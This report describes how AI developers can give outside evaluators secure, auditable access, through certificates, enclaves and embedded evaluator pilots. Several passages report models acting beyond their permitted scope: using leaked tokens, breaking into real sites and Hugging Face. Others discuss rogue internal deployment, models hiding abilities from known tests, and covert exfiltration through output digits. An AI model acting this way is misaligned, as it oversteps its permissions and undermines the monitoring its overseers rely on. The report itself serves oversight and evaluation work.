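Symantec blamed the browsers for ignoring the policy entries that the federal network uses. The excuse has some merit, but a CA that relies on these entries as limits should first find out whether the software that checks its certificates enforces them.

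An AI developer could make the same mistake. If the evaluators' bridge later connected to a bridge for universities, a student's certificate might have a valid chain to the developer's root. Authorisation should still keep the student out, but a server that admits anyone with a valid chain would let the student in. Developers should test their servers with certificates that ought to fail, such as a revoked one, one with a forbidden name and one whose chain runs through a second bridge.

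### Certificates compared with federation

| | Certificates through a bridge | Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evaluator's sign-in service have to be running? | No | Yes |
| How the evaluator removes a person | It revokes the certificate, and servers have to learn of this | It closes the work account, which blocks new sign-ins |
| Who learns of each sign-in | The developer, and the CA if the server asks it about revocation | The developer and the evaluator's identity provider |
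| Other uses | Signing reports, encrypting files | None |
| Main upkeep | A CA, smart cards, audits, policy mapping | An identity provider and a trust agreement |

Certificates help most in a secure room without an internet connection, where an evaluator might inspect a model's weights. A server there can't contact Larkfield's identity provider, but it can check a certificate if somebody regularly brings in a fresh revocation list.

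Certificates also allow each person's private key to stay on a smart card. This advantage is limited, because federation can require hardware keys too, and someone who steals a certificate authority's key can certify an impostor. But a certificate authority signs far less often than an identity provider, so it is easier to guard, and a bridge can stay disconnected from the internet most of the time. NIST's highest federation level can combine the two methods by requiring both a certificate and an assertion.

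An evaluator can also use a certificate to sign its report. Unlike an assertion that expires after five minutes, the signature could let a regulator check years later that nobody had altered the report, as long as the evaluator had added a trustworthy record of when it signed.

The administrative work is considerable. The FPKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the Federal Bridge Certification Authority* was at version 3.4 in 2024 and is now at 3.9, and connected bridges have to keep up with the changes. STRAC revised 22 sections and an appendix of its policy in November 2023, after a review against the federal policy, and revised it again a year later. A five-person evaluator could hardly do this work itself, but it could pay a commercial CA to do it.

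Federation seems the better choice for most AI evaluations, though government evaluators may be an exception. Staff at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, presumably already have federal smart cards, which a developer could accept without issuing new credentials. The developer would have to install or cross-certify the government's root certificate itself, because Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla don't include it by default. It would also need tight constraints to avoid trusting everyone the Federal Bridge connects.

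### Who could run a bridge for AI evaluation?

The existing bridges serve other fields, so the case for any particular operator rests on analysis of their rules.

The Federal Bridge itself is a poor fit for AI auditors. CAISI might sponsor an evaluator that tests models for the government, but an evaluator working only for private developers would struggle to show a benefit to the United States. The framework does accept applications from foreign governments' CAs, which could in principle help the UK AI Security Institute.

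CertiPath already has the staff, audits and rules to run a bridge. *Criteria and Methodologies* (Spencer, 2026) covers cross-certification with CertiPath's bridge and placing a CA under CertiPath's root. The second option might suit an evaluator that doesn't want to run a root. Because CertiPath connects to the Federal Bridge, an AI developer would have to restrict the certificate chains it accepts.

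The Frontier Model Forum could run a bridge for its members, but its members are developers. Whoever operates the bridge can cut an evaluator off from every developer with one revocation, and evaluators could reasonably worry about this after publishing a critical report. A new non-profit with evaluators and developers on its board would be more credible. It would need written grounds for revocation, a quick appeal process, an outside auditor, and funding to cover all of this before it had many members.

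For now, a developer that wants certificates could choose one commercial CA, require every evaluator to get smart cards from it, and admit only the people on a named list. The developer would need a link to only that CA, so it would not need a bridge.

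## How can a developer limit what an evaluator does and takes away?

Checking Tomasz's hardware key and his program's token only lets the developer confirm who is asking. The developer still has to decide what he may do and what he may take away. Larkfield, in turn, worries about what the developer could keep, because its 400 questions took months to write and each one it sends ends up on the developer's servers.

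### Permissions with an end date

Companies often grant permissions to a role instead of a person. A developer might define one role that can query a checkpoint and read its chain of thought, and another that can also read activations. It could then give an evaluator the first role on one project until 31 March. The server checks the role, project and date on every request, so the evaluator can't query another project's checkpoint or use this one after that date.

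Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, giving each person only the access their task needs. This principle is hard to apply to evaluations because an evaluator who finds something strange will want to look at things nobody listed at the start. A developer that keeps permissions narrow should be able to widen them within a day, or the evaluator may spend much of a three-week engagement waiting.

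Some actions warrant extra review even when the evaluator's role allows them. The developer could require one of its staff to approve any export of activations or any fine-tuning of a helpful-only model. But the approver works for the company being tested and could stall an embarrassing experiment. Stalling would be harder to hide if the developer had to answer each request by a deadline and put any refusal in writing for the evaluator to keep.

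### Logs that neither side can quietly edit

Permissions don't stop Tomasz from misusing the access he has, so the developer also keeps a log of what he does. But if the two organisations disagree about who downloaded a transcript, Larkfield has to trust a record that the developer could have edited.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. The developer's software computes a short fingerprint of each entry and copies it into the next one. The fingerprints here are shortened; real ones often have 64 characters.

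| Entry | Fingerprint of the entry before | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02, Tomasz, 40 queries to checkpoint 3 | None | a41f |
| 9:15, Tomasz, read 40 chains of thought | a41f | 07c9 |
| 9:31, overnight test program, 900 queries to checkpoint 3 | 07c9 | e2b6 |

If somebody changes "40 queries" to "4,000", the first fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in the second entry. The developer could hide this by recomputing the whole chain, so it should send Larkfield the latest fingerprint every hour. If the developer later rewrote the chain, it would no longer match a fingerprint that Larkfield already holds. The chain can't show an event that the developer never logged, but Larkfield can catch some omissions by keeping signed receipts for its own requests.

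*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a similar separation for a system that scores grant applications. The model runs on protected hardware that signs each result before releasing it, and a tamper-evident log is kept outside that hardware.

A full log also contains every test question. Larkfield might prefer the log to hold only a fingerprint of each question, computed from the question and a secret random number so that nobody can guess a short question and check the guess against the log. If the developer suspected misuse, Larkfield could reveal the question and the random number, and the developer could check them against the fingerprint. The developer would lose the chance to spot misuse as it happened, and the arrangement achieves little if the model's server can read the questions anyway.

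### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to identify the risks of each kind of access. It held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of developers and evaluators. Google supported the project. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) presents the result.

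Hurel and colleagues' matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. A rating of "high" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement, and they call them indicative. Two of the eight rows are shown here as columns.

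| Risk | Sending prompts and reading outputs | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium: outputs can train an imitation | Medium: a thief could take weights stripped of safety training |
| Reconstructing how the developer made it | Low: probing maps its abilities | Not applicable |
| Tampering | Not applicable | High: poisoned data, backdoors |
| Getting round safeguards | High: refusals reveal weak points | High: fine-tuning can undo safety training |
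| Use for real-world harm | Medium: a working attack can spread | High: someone could trigger a backdoor |
| Accidental exposure | Low: a weakness might slip out | Medium: an experiment may have unforeseen effects |
| Stolen credentials | Medium: testers may store them badly | Medium: an intruder could gain wider privileges |
| Access that outlasts the work | Medium: slow, steady extraction | High: unauthorised changes could continue |

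Tomasz's 400 questions fall in the first column. The "high" in that column matters less than it sounds, because any customer can attack a released model the same way. A query limit and an automatic end date would address most of the remaining risk.

One of his colleagues might want to fine-tune the model on chemistry papers to find the limit of what it can do. The matrix rates four of the risks in the second column as high. If the developer gives her an isolated copy and deletes it afterwards, her changes can't reach customers, so the risk of tampering mostly disappears, but theft of that copy would still be a serious problem.

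The matrix has some odd gaps, so it works better as a checklist than as a score. It marks access that outlasts the work as "not applicable" to reading a model's internals, although a forgotten account that can read weights looks like one of the worst things a developer could leave behind. Hurel and colleagues also conclude that leftover access makes threats worse across every kind of access. Their list of countermeasures has no entry for tampering, though they consider changing a model's internals the riskiest kind of access.

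Most of the countermeasures are familiar: credentials that expire automatically, reviewed session logs, a security assessment of the evaluator before the engagement, and a checklist for when it ends. Hurel and colleagues assign the technical measures to the developer and nearly all the procedural and contractual ones to both sides jointly.

None of these measures can take back a file after the developer has shared it. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer worried about such a leak will want evaluators to study the weights without holding a copy.

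### Examining weights inside a sealed machine

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes running the evaluation on hardware that hides it from the machine's operator. A standard interface would return measurements while the raw weights stay inside, and a controlled exit would limit what the evaluator can take away.

The hardware part relies on confidential computing. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and encrypts all of the area's data in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The chip also creates a separate key for encrypting memory each time the enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

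Before sending anything, the developer and Larkfield each have to check that the enclave is genuine and runs the software they agreed on. This check is called remote attestation.

1. As the enclave starts, it computes a fingerprint of each layer of software, from the firmware up to the evaluation program.
2. Larkfield sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created.
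4. Larkfield verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificates. The random number rules out an old report.
5. Larkfield compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It can work these out by building the software from its public source code, provided that the same source always produces exactly the same file.
6. If everything matches, Larkfield uses the enclave's public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends its test. The developer makes the same checks before it sends the weights.

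Attestation shows which program an enclave is running, but somebody still has to read that program to check that it is safe. An enclave can produce a valid attestation for software that allows remote logins or sends the model weights to an outsider. The software therefore has to leave out remote logins and restrict outgoing connections.

The next part is the interface, which the ICML paper calls an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes what looks like the same design or a close relative, published by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. An auditor can record activations, push them in a chosen direction, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handled a piece of text. Tomasz could, for example, request a lie detector's score for each of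 his 400 answers, computed from the activations at one layer.

The paper presents a formal threat model and says the controlled exit limits how much an evaluator could extract. It also describes three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently between the parties. According to the paper, the confidential-computing hardware is ready for production, but somebody still has to build and test the interface, so the safety argument applies to a design that hasn't yet been tested as a whole.

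### What may leave the machine

Controlling what leaves the system matters because a model's activations can take up far more space than an evaluator's scores. In a model like Llama 70B, each of the 80 layers produces 8,192 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). At two bytes per number, that makes about 1.3 megabytes per token. If Tomasz's questions and answers come to 200,000 tokens, the full activations fill about 262 gigabytes, almost twice the size of the model itself. One score per answer fits in a few kilobytes.

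Capping how much data can leave therefore protects the weights quite well. If the cap were 100 megabytes a day, an evaluator would need nearly four years to smuggle out the model's 140 gigabytes.

The cap protects small secrets much less. A model's number of layers fits in one byte, and McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. Malicious code could also hide information in the last digits of ordinary-looking scores. If ten digits of each score were available for hidden data, 400 scores could carry about 1,660 bytes, enough for a page of text. Rounding every score to two digits cuts this to about 330 bytes but makes the analysis somewhat less precise.

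An employee of the developer could also review each export, but they could then block an unfavorable result. It seems better for both sides to agree on the code and the output format beforehand, and to automatically release any output that fits the format. In the system that Trask and colleagues use, both parties approve the computation before it runs, when neither knows the result.

### What it costs and whom one has to trust

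The hardware protection itself adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Looking inside the model adds more. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, Pour Demain measured 33% to 38% with an interpretability tool attached. Its tests included GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics processors (GPUs).

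McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so it has a stake in the figures. However, it published a useful breakdown for another model.

| Set-up | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Same, with recorded instructions turned off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With the interpretability tool | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

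Model software normally records a long sequence of GPU instructions once and replays it for each token. The interpretability tool has to run its own code between the layers, so it turns off this replay. The CPU then has to send many more messages to the GPU, and confidential mode encrypts each one.

The percentages understate the total slowdown because they compare slow runs with other slow runs. The time rises from 0.445 seconds in the fastest row to 2.168 seconds in the last, nearly fivefold, and most of the increase comes from the tool. Leaving the shortcut on for uninspected layers should recover some of that time, though the slowdown hardly matters for 400 questions.

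The trust assumptions are harder to assess. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude. *Crypto x AI* adds that the cloud company must guard the hardware against physical attack, whereas *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, says memory encryption stops even physical attackers. The more cautious view in *Crypto x AI* seems right, and the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, shares it. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) lists vulnerabilities and a lack of security certification, and recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence.

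### Clean rooms and supervised work on site

McCann-Sayles and Verma call this kind of sealed machine a verifiable clean room. There are two older alternatives. The evaluator can work under supervision at the developer's office, as embedded evaluators at OpenAI do, or both sides can give their material to a third party that runs the test. *TRUCE* (2024) presents the third-party option alongside enclaves.

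| | Verifiable clean room | Supervised work on site | Trusted third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the test questions | The evaluator | The evaluator, and probably the developer | The evaluator and the third party |
| Following up a surprise | Slow, since both sides approve new code | Quick | Depends on the third party's staff |
| What can leave | Outputs in an agreed format | Approved files, and whatever people remember | Whatever the third party releases |
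| Whom one has to trust | Chip maker, cloud company, authors of the software | Both organisations' staff | The third party |

A clean room suits a fixed test that an evaluator wants to repeat on many models, but it is poorly suited to an investigation, where each question depends on the last answer and the evaluator may need the developer's staff to explain, for example, why a training run was restarted. An evaluator working at the developer's office can ask them, but will also leave knowing trade secrets. An organisation that needs both kinds of evaluation could investigate on site and run its private benchmark in the clean room.

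### Keeping the evaluator's tests secret

The developer can read every question that Tomasz sends to an ordinary endpoint. It might train on the questions by accident, since companies collect text on a huge scale. Trask and colleagues cite research by Xu and others that found strong signs of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models. A developer could also train on the questions deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the tests could train a model to behave safely only on those tests, or to hide an ability they measure.

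Evaluators can write new questions for each test, as OpenAI recommends where possible, but good questions on biology or cyberattacks are expensive. The usual protection is a contract in which the developer promises to keep no logs. Larkfield can't check whether the developer keeps that promise, and an engineer can break it by accidentally leaving a debugging tool on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have considered carefully how to protect developers during evaluations but have often overlooked the evaluators.

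In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a technical alternative. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, inside an enclave. The auditing institute AVERI used prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts about harmful content in the local context. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

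Code was the hardest part, because each side wants to read everything that will run in the enclave, in case it leaks their material, but the developer's code for running the model is a trade secret. Trask and colleagues' solution lets a party black out parts of its code if software can verify that those parts call only functions from an approved list. A function that adds or multiplies arrays of numbers can't send anything over a network, so a blacked-out passage made only of such functions can't either.

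Google's code didn't meet that standard. AVERI accepted that some parts could not be inspected or checked against the list, because replacing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Since Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, the evaluators had to rely partly on Google for protection from Google. This was still much better than sending the prompts to an ordinary endpoint, where the developer can read them without breaking into anything.

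The pilot also used a single GPU, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues expect to extend the method to clusters, and say that legal agreements and code review are now bigger obstacles than computing. The method has progressed since the first attempt, a 2024 trial that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK's institute. That trial used only public material, namely GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the run took under two hours once everything was in the enclave.

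An evaluator can't simply order such a test. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google's commercial service for running Gemini doesn't offer enclaves to customers who call the model, and that OpenAI and Anthropic document no confidential service for running their models. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for such a service.

Enclaves could also help customers detect when a developer has silently swapped the audited model for another. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes that an auditor test a particular file of weights and issue a certificate tied to the file's fingerprint. A server running open-source code in an enclave would later report the fingerprint of the weights it had loaded. A customer could then check that these were the weights the auditor had tested, without seeing the weights themselves.

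A developer that can't see the questions can't tell a test about nerve agents from a real attempt to make one, or spot a badly written question that makes its model look dangerous. Hiding the questions also doesn't reduce evaluation awareness, because the model still reads every prompt and may recognise a test from its style.

### OpenAI's response to the incidents of July 2026

The limits above apply to people and their programs. In July 2026, the models under test themselves acted outside the limits of their tests, from evaluators' machines. OpenAI (2026) published its account on 4 August in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

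The UK AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated network. It gave them real internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. It told the models which networks they could attack and named several they could not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute counted 19 events outside the permitted scope, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another developer's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another model had left in public view and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the set-up didn't work.

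At Irregular, a security firm, a configuration error gave models internet access they were not supposed to have. The invented name of a target happened to match a real website. A model broke into that site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, and found and used credentials to operate it.

In both incidents, the evaluators lacked a control over what a model could reach from their machines. A permission at the developer's endpoint would not have prevented either incident, because both evaluators were querying OpenAI's models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI had authorised them to do. A scope that lists only checkpoints and query limits leaves out the control that was missing.

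The evaluators acted first. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular paused its evaluations, notified those affected, added safeguards to its test environment, and began a white paper on running such tests safely.

OpenAI promised that in the following weeks it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, incident reporting and when to stop a test. OpenAI also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers.

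This was a list of things to examine, and OpenAI does not appear to have published what it decided. The tighter safeguards reported in the news that month applied to OpenAI's own systems and put no new condition on outside evaluators. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 7 August the company paused internal work on Astra, a model then in development, until it could meet stricter security controls.

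## What access have developers given outside evaluators so far?

The evaluators in the July incidents ran OpenAI's models from their own machines, as most outside evaluators have done. METR also worked remotely when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it API access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the raw chain of thought and received a guide for outside assessors on running the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

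In November 2025, OpenAI said that by default it gives outside testers models that are public or ready for release, and that it adds helpful-only versions or private information when a question requires them. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of scheming, hacking, planning laboratory work and working alone on long tasks. It also asked subject experts to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model. The experts scored how much the model could help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

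An evaluator can learn a lot about a finished model this way. It's much harder to find out remotely how the developer trained it, what it did inside the company before release, or whether anybody there was watching it. In 2026, developers made four sets of arrangements that gave evaluators more access, and METR took part in all of them.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether a model could begin a rogue deployment, in which AI agents run on a company's computers without the company's permission.

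Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR led the work. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, in *Landmark new METR report*, describes it as the first systematic study of what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. The developers answered a questionnaire about key claims. David Rein also worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer, looking for ways a model could get round the company's defences, and found several weaknesses.

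METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", for example to get more computing power. METR could not have reached a conclusion like this through API access to one model, because it depends heavily on the company's monitoring and on which of its systems a model can reach.

The questionnaire is weaker evidence than Rein's work because the developers were describing themselves, whereas Rein could look for weaknesses that Anthropic had not listed. However, his work covers only one of the four companies.

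A questionnaire is easy to repeat, though. OpenAI updated its answers a month later for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, so METR could combine a remote test of the model with current information about the company.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then brought in Wijk, Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who works for the non-profit Redwood Research and was on contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 26 August 2026) describes their access in detail.

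OpenAI set the period the team could study, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation covered seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, OpenAI's own investigation, or its plans to fix the problems, so the team could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

The original plan was for two days on the premises, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report to OpenAI, the team raised questions about how the company had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear these up and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

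This fuller set arrived 17 days after the work began. If the team had published after the first visit, they would have got at least one detail wrong. They thought a word that kept appearing in the records referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

By the end, METR had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also set unusually high usage limits for the AI models used in the analysis. METR took no payment but accepted free API credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

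The team of three worked for six days. To read every transcript in that time, each person would have had to finish 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. The team instead gave much of the reading to AI agents. According to Greenblatt, quoted in Mother Jones, the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted over 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. The team reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions pointed out in the text.

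OpenAI selected the records that the investigation relied on, and even the final set was missing a small part of the agents' activity. But the team noticed the gaps, put them in writing and got most of what it asked for. This would have been much harder if OpenAI had limited the team to the original two days.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the advance of AI models. The first step in his plan was to bring outside evaluators into the laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

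The phrase is vague because employees at the same company have different access. An accountant may never see a model's training records, while an alignment researcher may need them every day. METR later proposed a more useful standard, which compares an evaluator's access with that of an employee who studies similar questions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published that month, also argues for embedding, on the grounds that outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. A model might do serious damage inside the company long before then, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger may also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every place it uses the model.

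Apollo argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which it says arose much earlier in development. That is convincing for one of the models in OpenAI's hacking test, an internal model. It is less convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR had examined that model's final checkpoint in June, before OpenAI used it in the same test in July. A better argument for GPT-5.6 Sol is that an evaluator with API access to one model can't see how thousands of agents behave together in the developer's own test environment.

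### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access on 15 October, about a month after the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR employees can use internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Naming a particular group of employees makes the promise of "employee-level" access easier to check. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

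Anthropic withholds a few categories of information from outside evaluators, including customer data, protected exchanges with lawyers and the architecture of its models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share those details after an internal review when the stakes are high enough.

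These exceptions probably matter little for reading training records or studying how Anthropic handles an incident. They could matter more for interpretability, which requires knowing how a model's parts fit together, and for learning how models behave with real customers.

METR also keeps the six-person team's work hidden from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the team can't easily ask colleagues outside it to check a surprising result.

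Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits the comparison isn't perfect. One difference is that METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while the six people at Anthropic will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He expects important things to go unread. METR's experience at OpenAI supports him. Three people there needed AI agents to read the records of a single incident, and the Anthropic team, though it has more time, has far more to cover.

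Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and looser publication terms. METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest level.

Anthropic made an agreement with Accenture in September, before METR moved in. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will do the testing. The agreement left the funding and many details undecided, and there still appears to be no start date. Clubic lists Accenture among Anthropic's partners in the three-level system but doesn't give its level. Anthropic has said it is in early discussions with several other organisations.

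### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, two months after Altman's pledge. It also presented them as part of its commitments under a White House accord. The four assessors have separate agreements and do quite different work.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research has the largest announced team. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months on the four claims about whether models secretly act against their developers, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

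OpenAI planned the assessment in two stages. For the first, it offered selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints and test results, along with the training records and monitoring data needed to assess the claims. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will receive relevant code and results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Where available, these results include the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. Apollo could compare the two to look for cases in which a model planned to deceive someone and then received a high reward.

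OpenAI gives access only for agreed claims and for particular models and periods. It may withhold information that is technically infeasible to share, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but outsiders will find compliance hard to check because a damaging training record may well also contain trade secrets.

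#### METR

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can query checkpoints from the run, read transcripts from training and testing, and see what the monitors recorded. METR decides what to search for and prioritize within that run.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement, which thezvi quotes at length, that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two organisations have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but still have to settle its scope.

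#### Transluce

Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to measure. It will not look for misaligned behaviour directly. Examining the tests is useful because OpenAI relies on such tests when no outside evaluators are involved.

The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce has negotiated access to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. OpenAI uses at least one of these models only internally. Transluce's staff can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents setting out OpenAI's case that its models are safe. They may run some of their own tools and tests on the models they can access.

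Transluce takes no payment for the work. It plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. Transluce and OpenAI have not yet settled the details.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to study models' internals during training, find unwanted behaviour and help correct it. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of them.

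This seems closer to consulting than auditing, and thezvi makes much the same point. It could still make models safer, but a firm that helps correct a training run is not well placed to judge afterwards whether the run was sound.

### The rules for working inside OpenAI

Along with the pilots, OpenAI published a protocol that covers issues such as scope, a secure place to work, discussions with employees, and disputes. The assessors have described how it works in practice.

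Each engagement starts with an agreed scope and a list of the access, resources and safety arrangements it needs. If Transluce later finds that it needs more access, it can ask for it, and OpenAI decides whether to give it. Transluce has said it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to approve reasonable requests, because a refusal will appear in the final report.

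Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It provides the devices, computing and temporary workspace. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's team also works on OpenAI's computers. Evaluators would be wise to agree with the developer beforehand on whether it may read the notes they write on its machines.

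If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which it may also approach directly. The committee oversees the company independently of its managers, so appealing to it is better than appealing to the people who made the original decision. But the committee is still a body within OpenAI, and a six-week pilot could be half over before it answers.

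Conversations with staff have the tightest rules. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may discuss confidential matters with, though Apollo can suggest names, and formal conversations must go on record. If an employee not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio.

Apollo can't automatically use what it learns in these conversations as evidence in its public report. OpenAI must formally confirm the information, or Apollo must establish it by other means. This rule is reasonable, since an employee may repeat a rumour or misunderstand another team's work. The rule about unapproved employees is more worrying, because it means that someone who wants to warn Apollo about a hidden problem can't do so in confidence. OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers may make others even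 more cautious.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Many AI safety researchers think the pilots fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Those two are presumably Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI's plans for them include talking to researchers who can provide context. She also said that none of the four can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use.

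The lack of access to Slack matters because formal documents usually record decisions after people have made them. An evaluator reading the messages might learn that an engineer doubted a test, or that someone turned off a monitor for an afternoon. A company has legitimate reasons to keep some conversations private, such as those about legal advice or personal matters. It could exclude those channels and still open the ones where staff discuss training and safety.

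Thezvi objects that the pilots are short and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo's work on monitoring will touch on this, but a company could still pass all four assessments while ignoring a rule that none of them covers.

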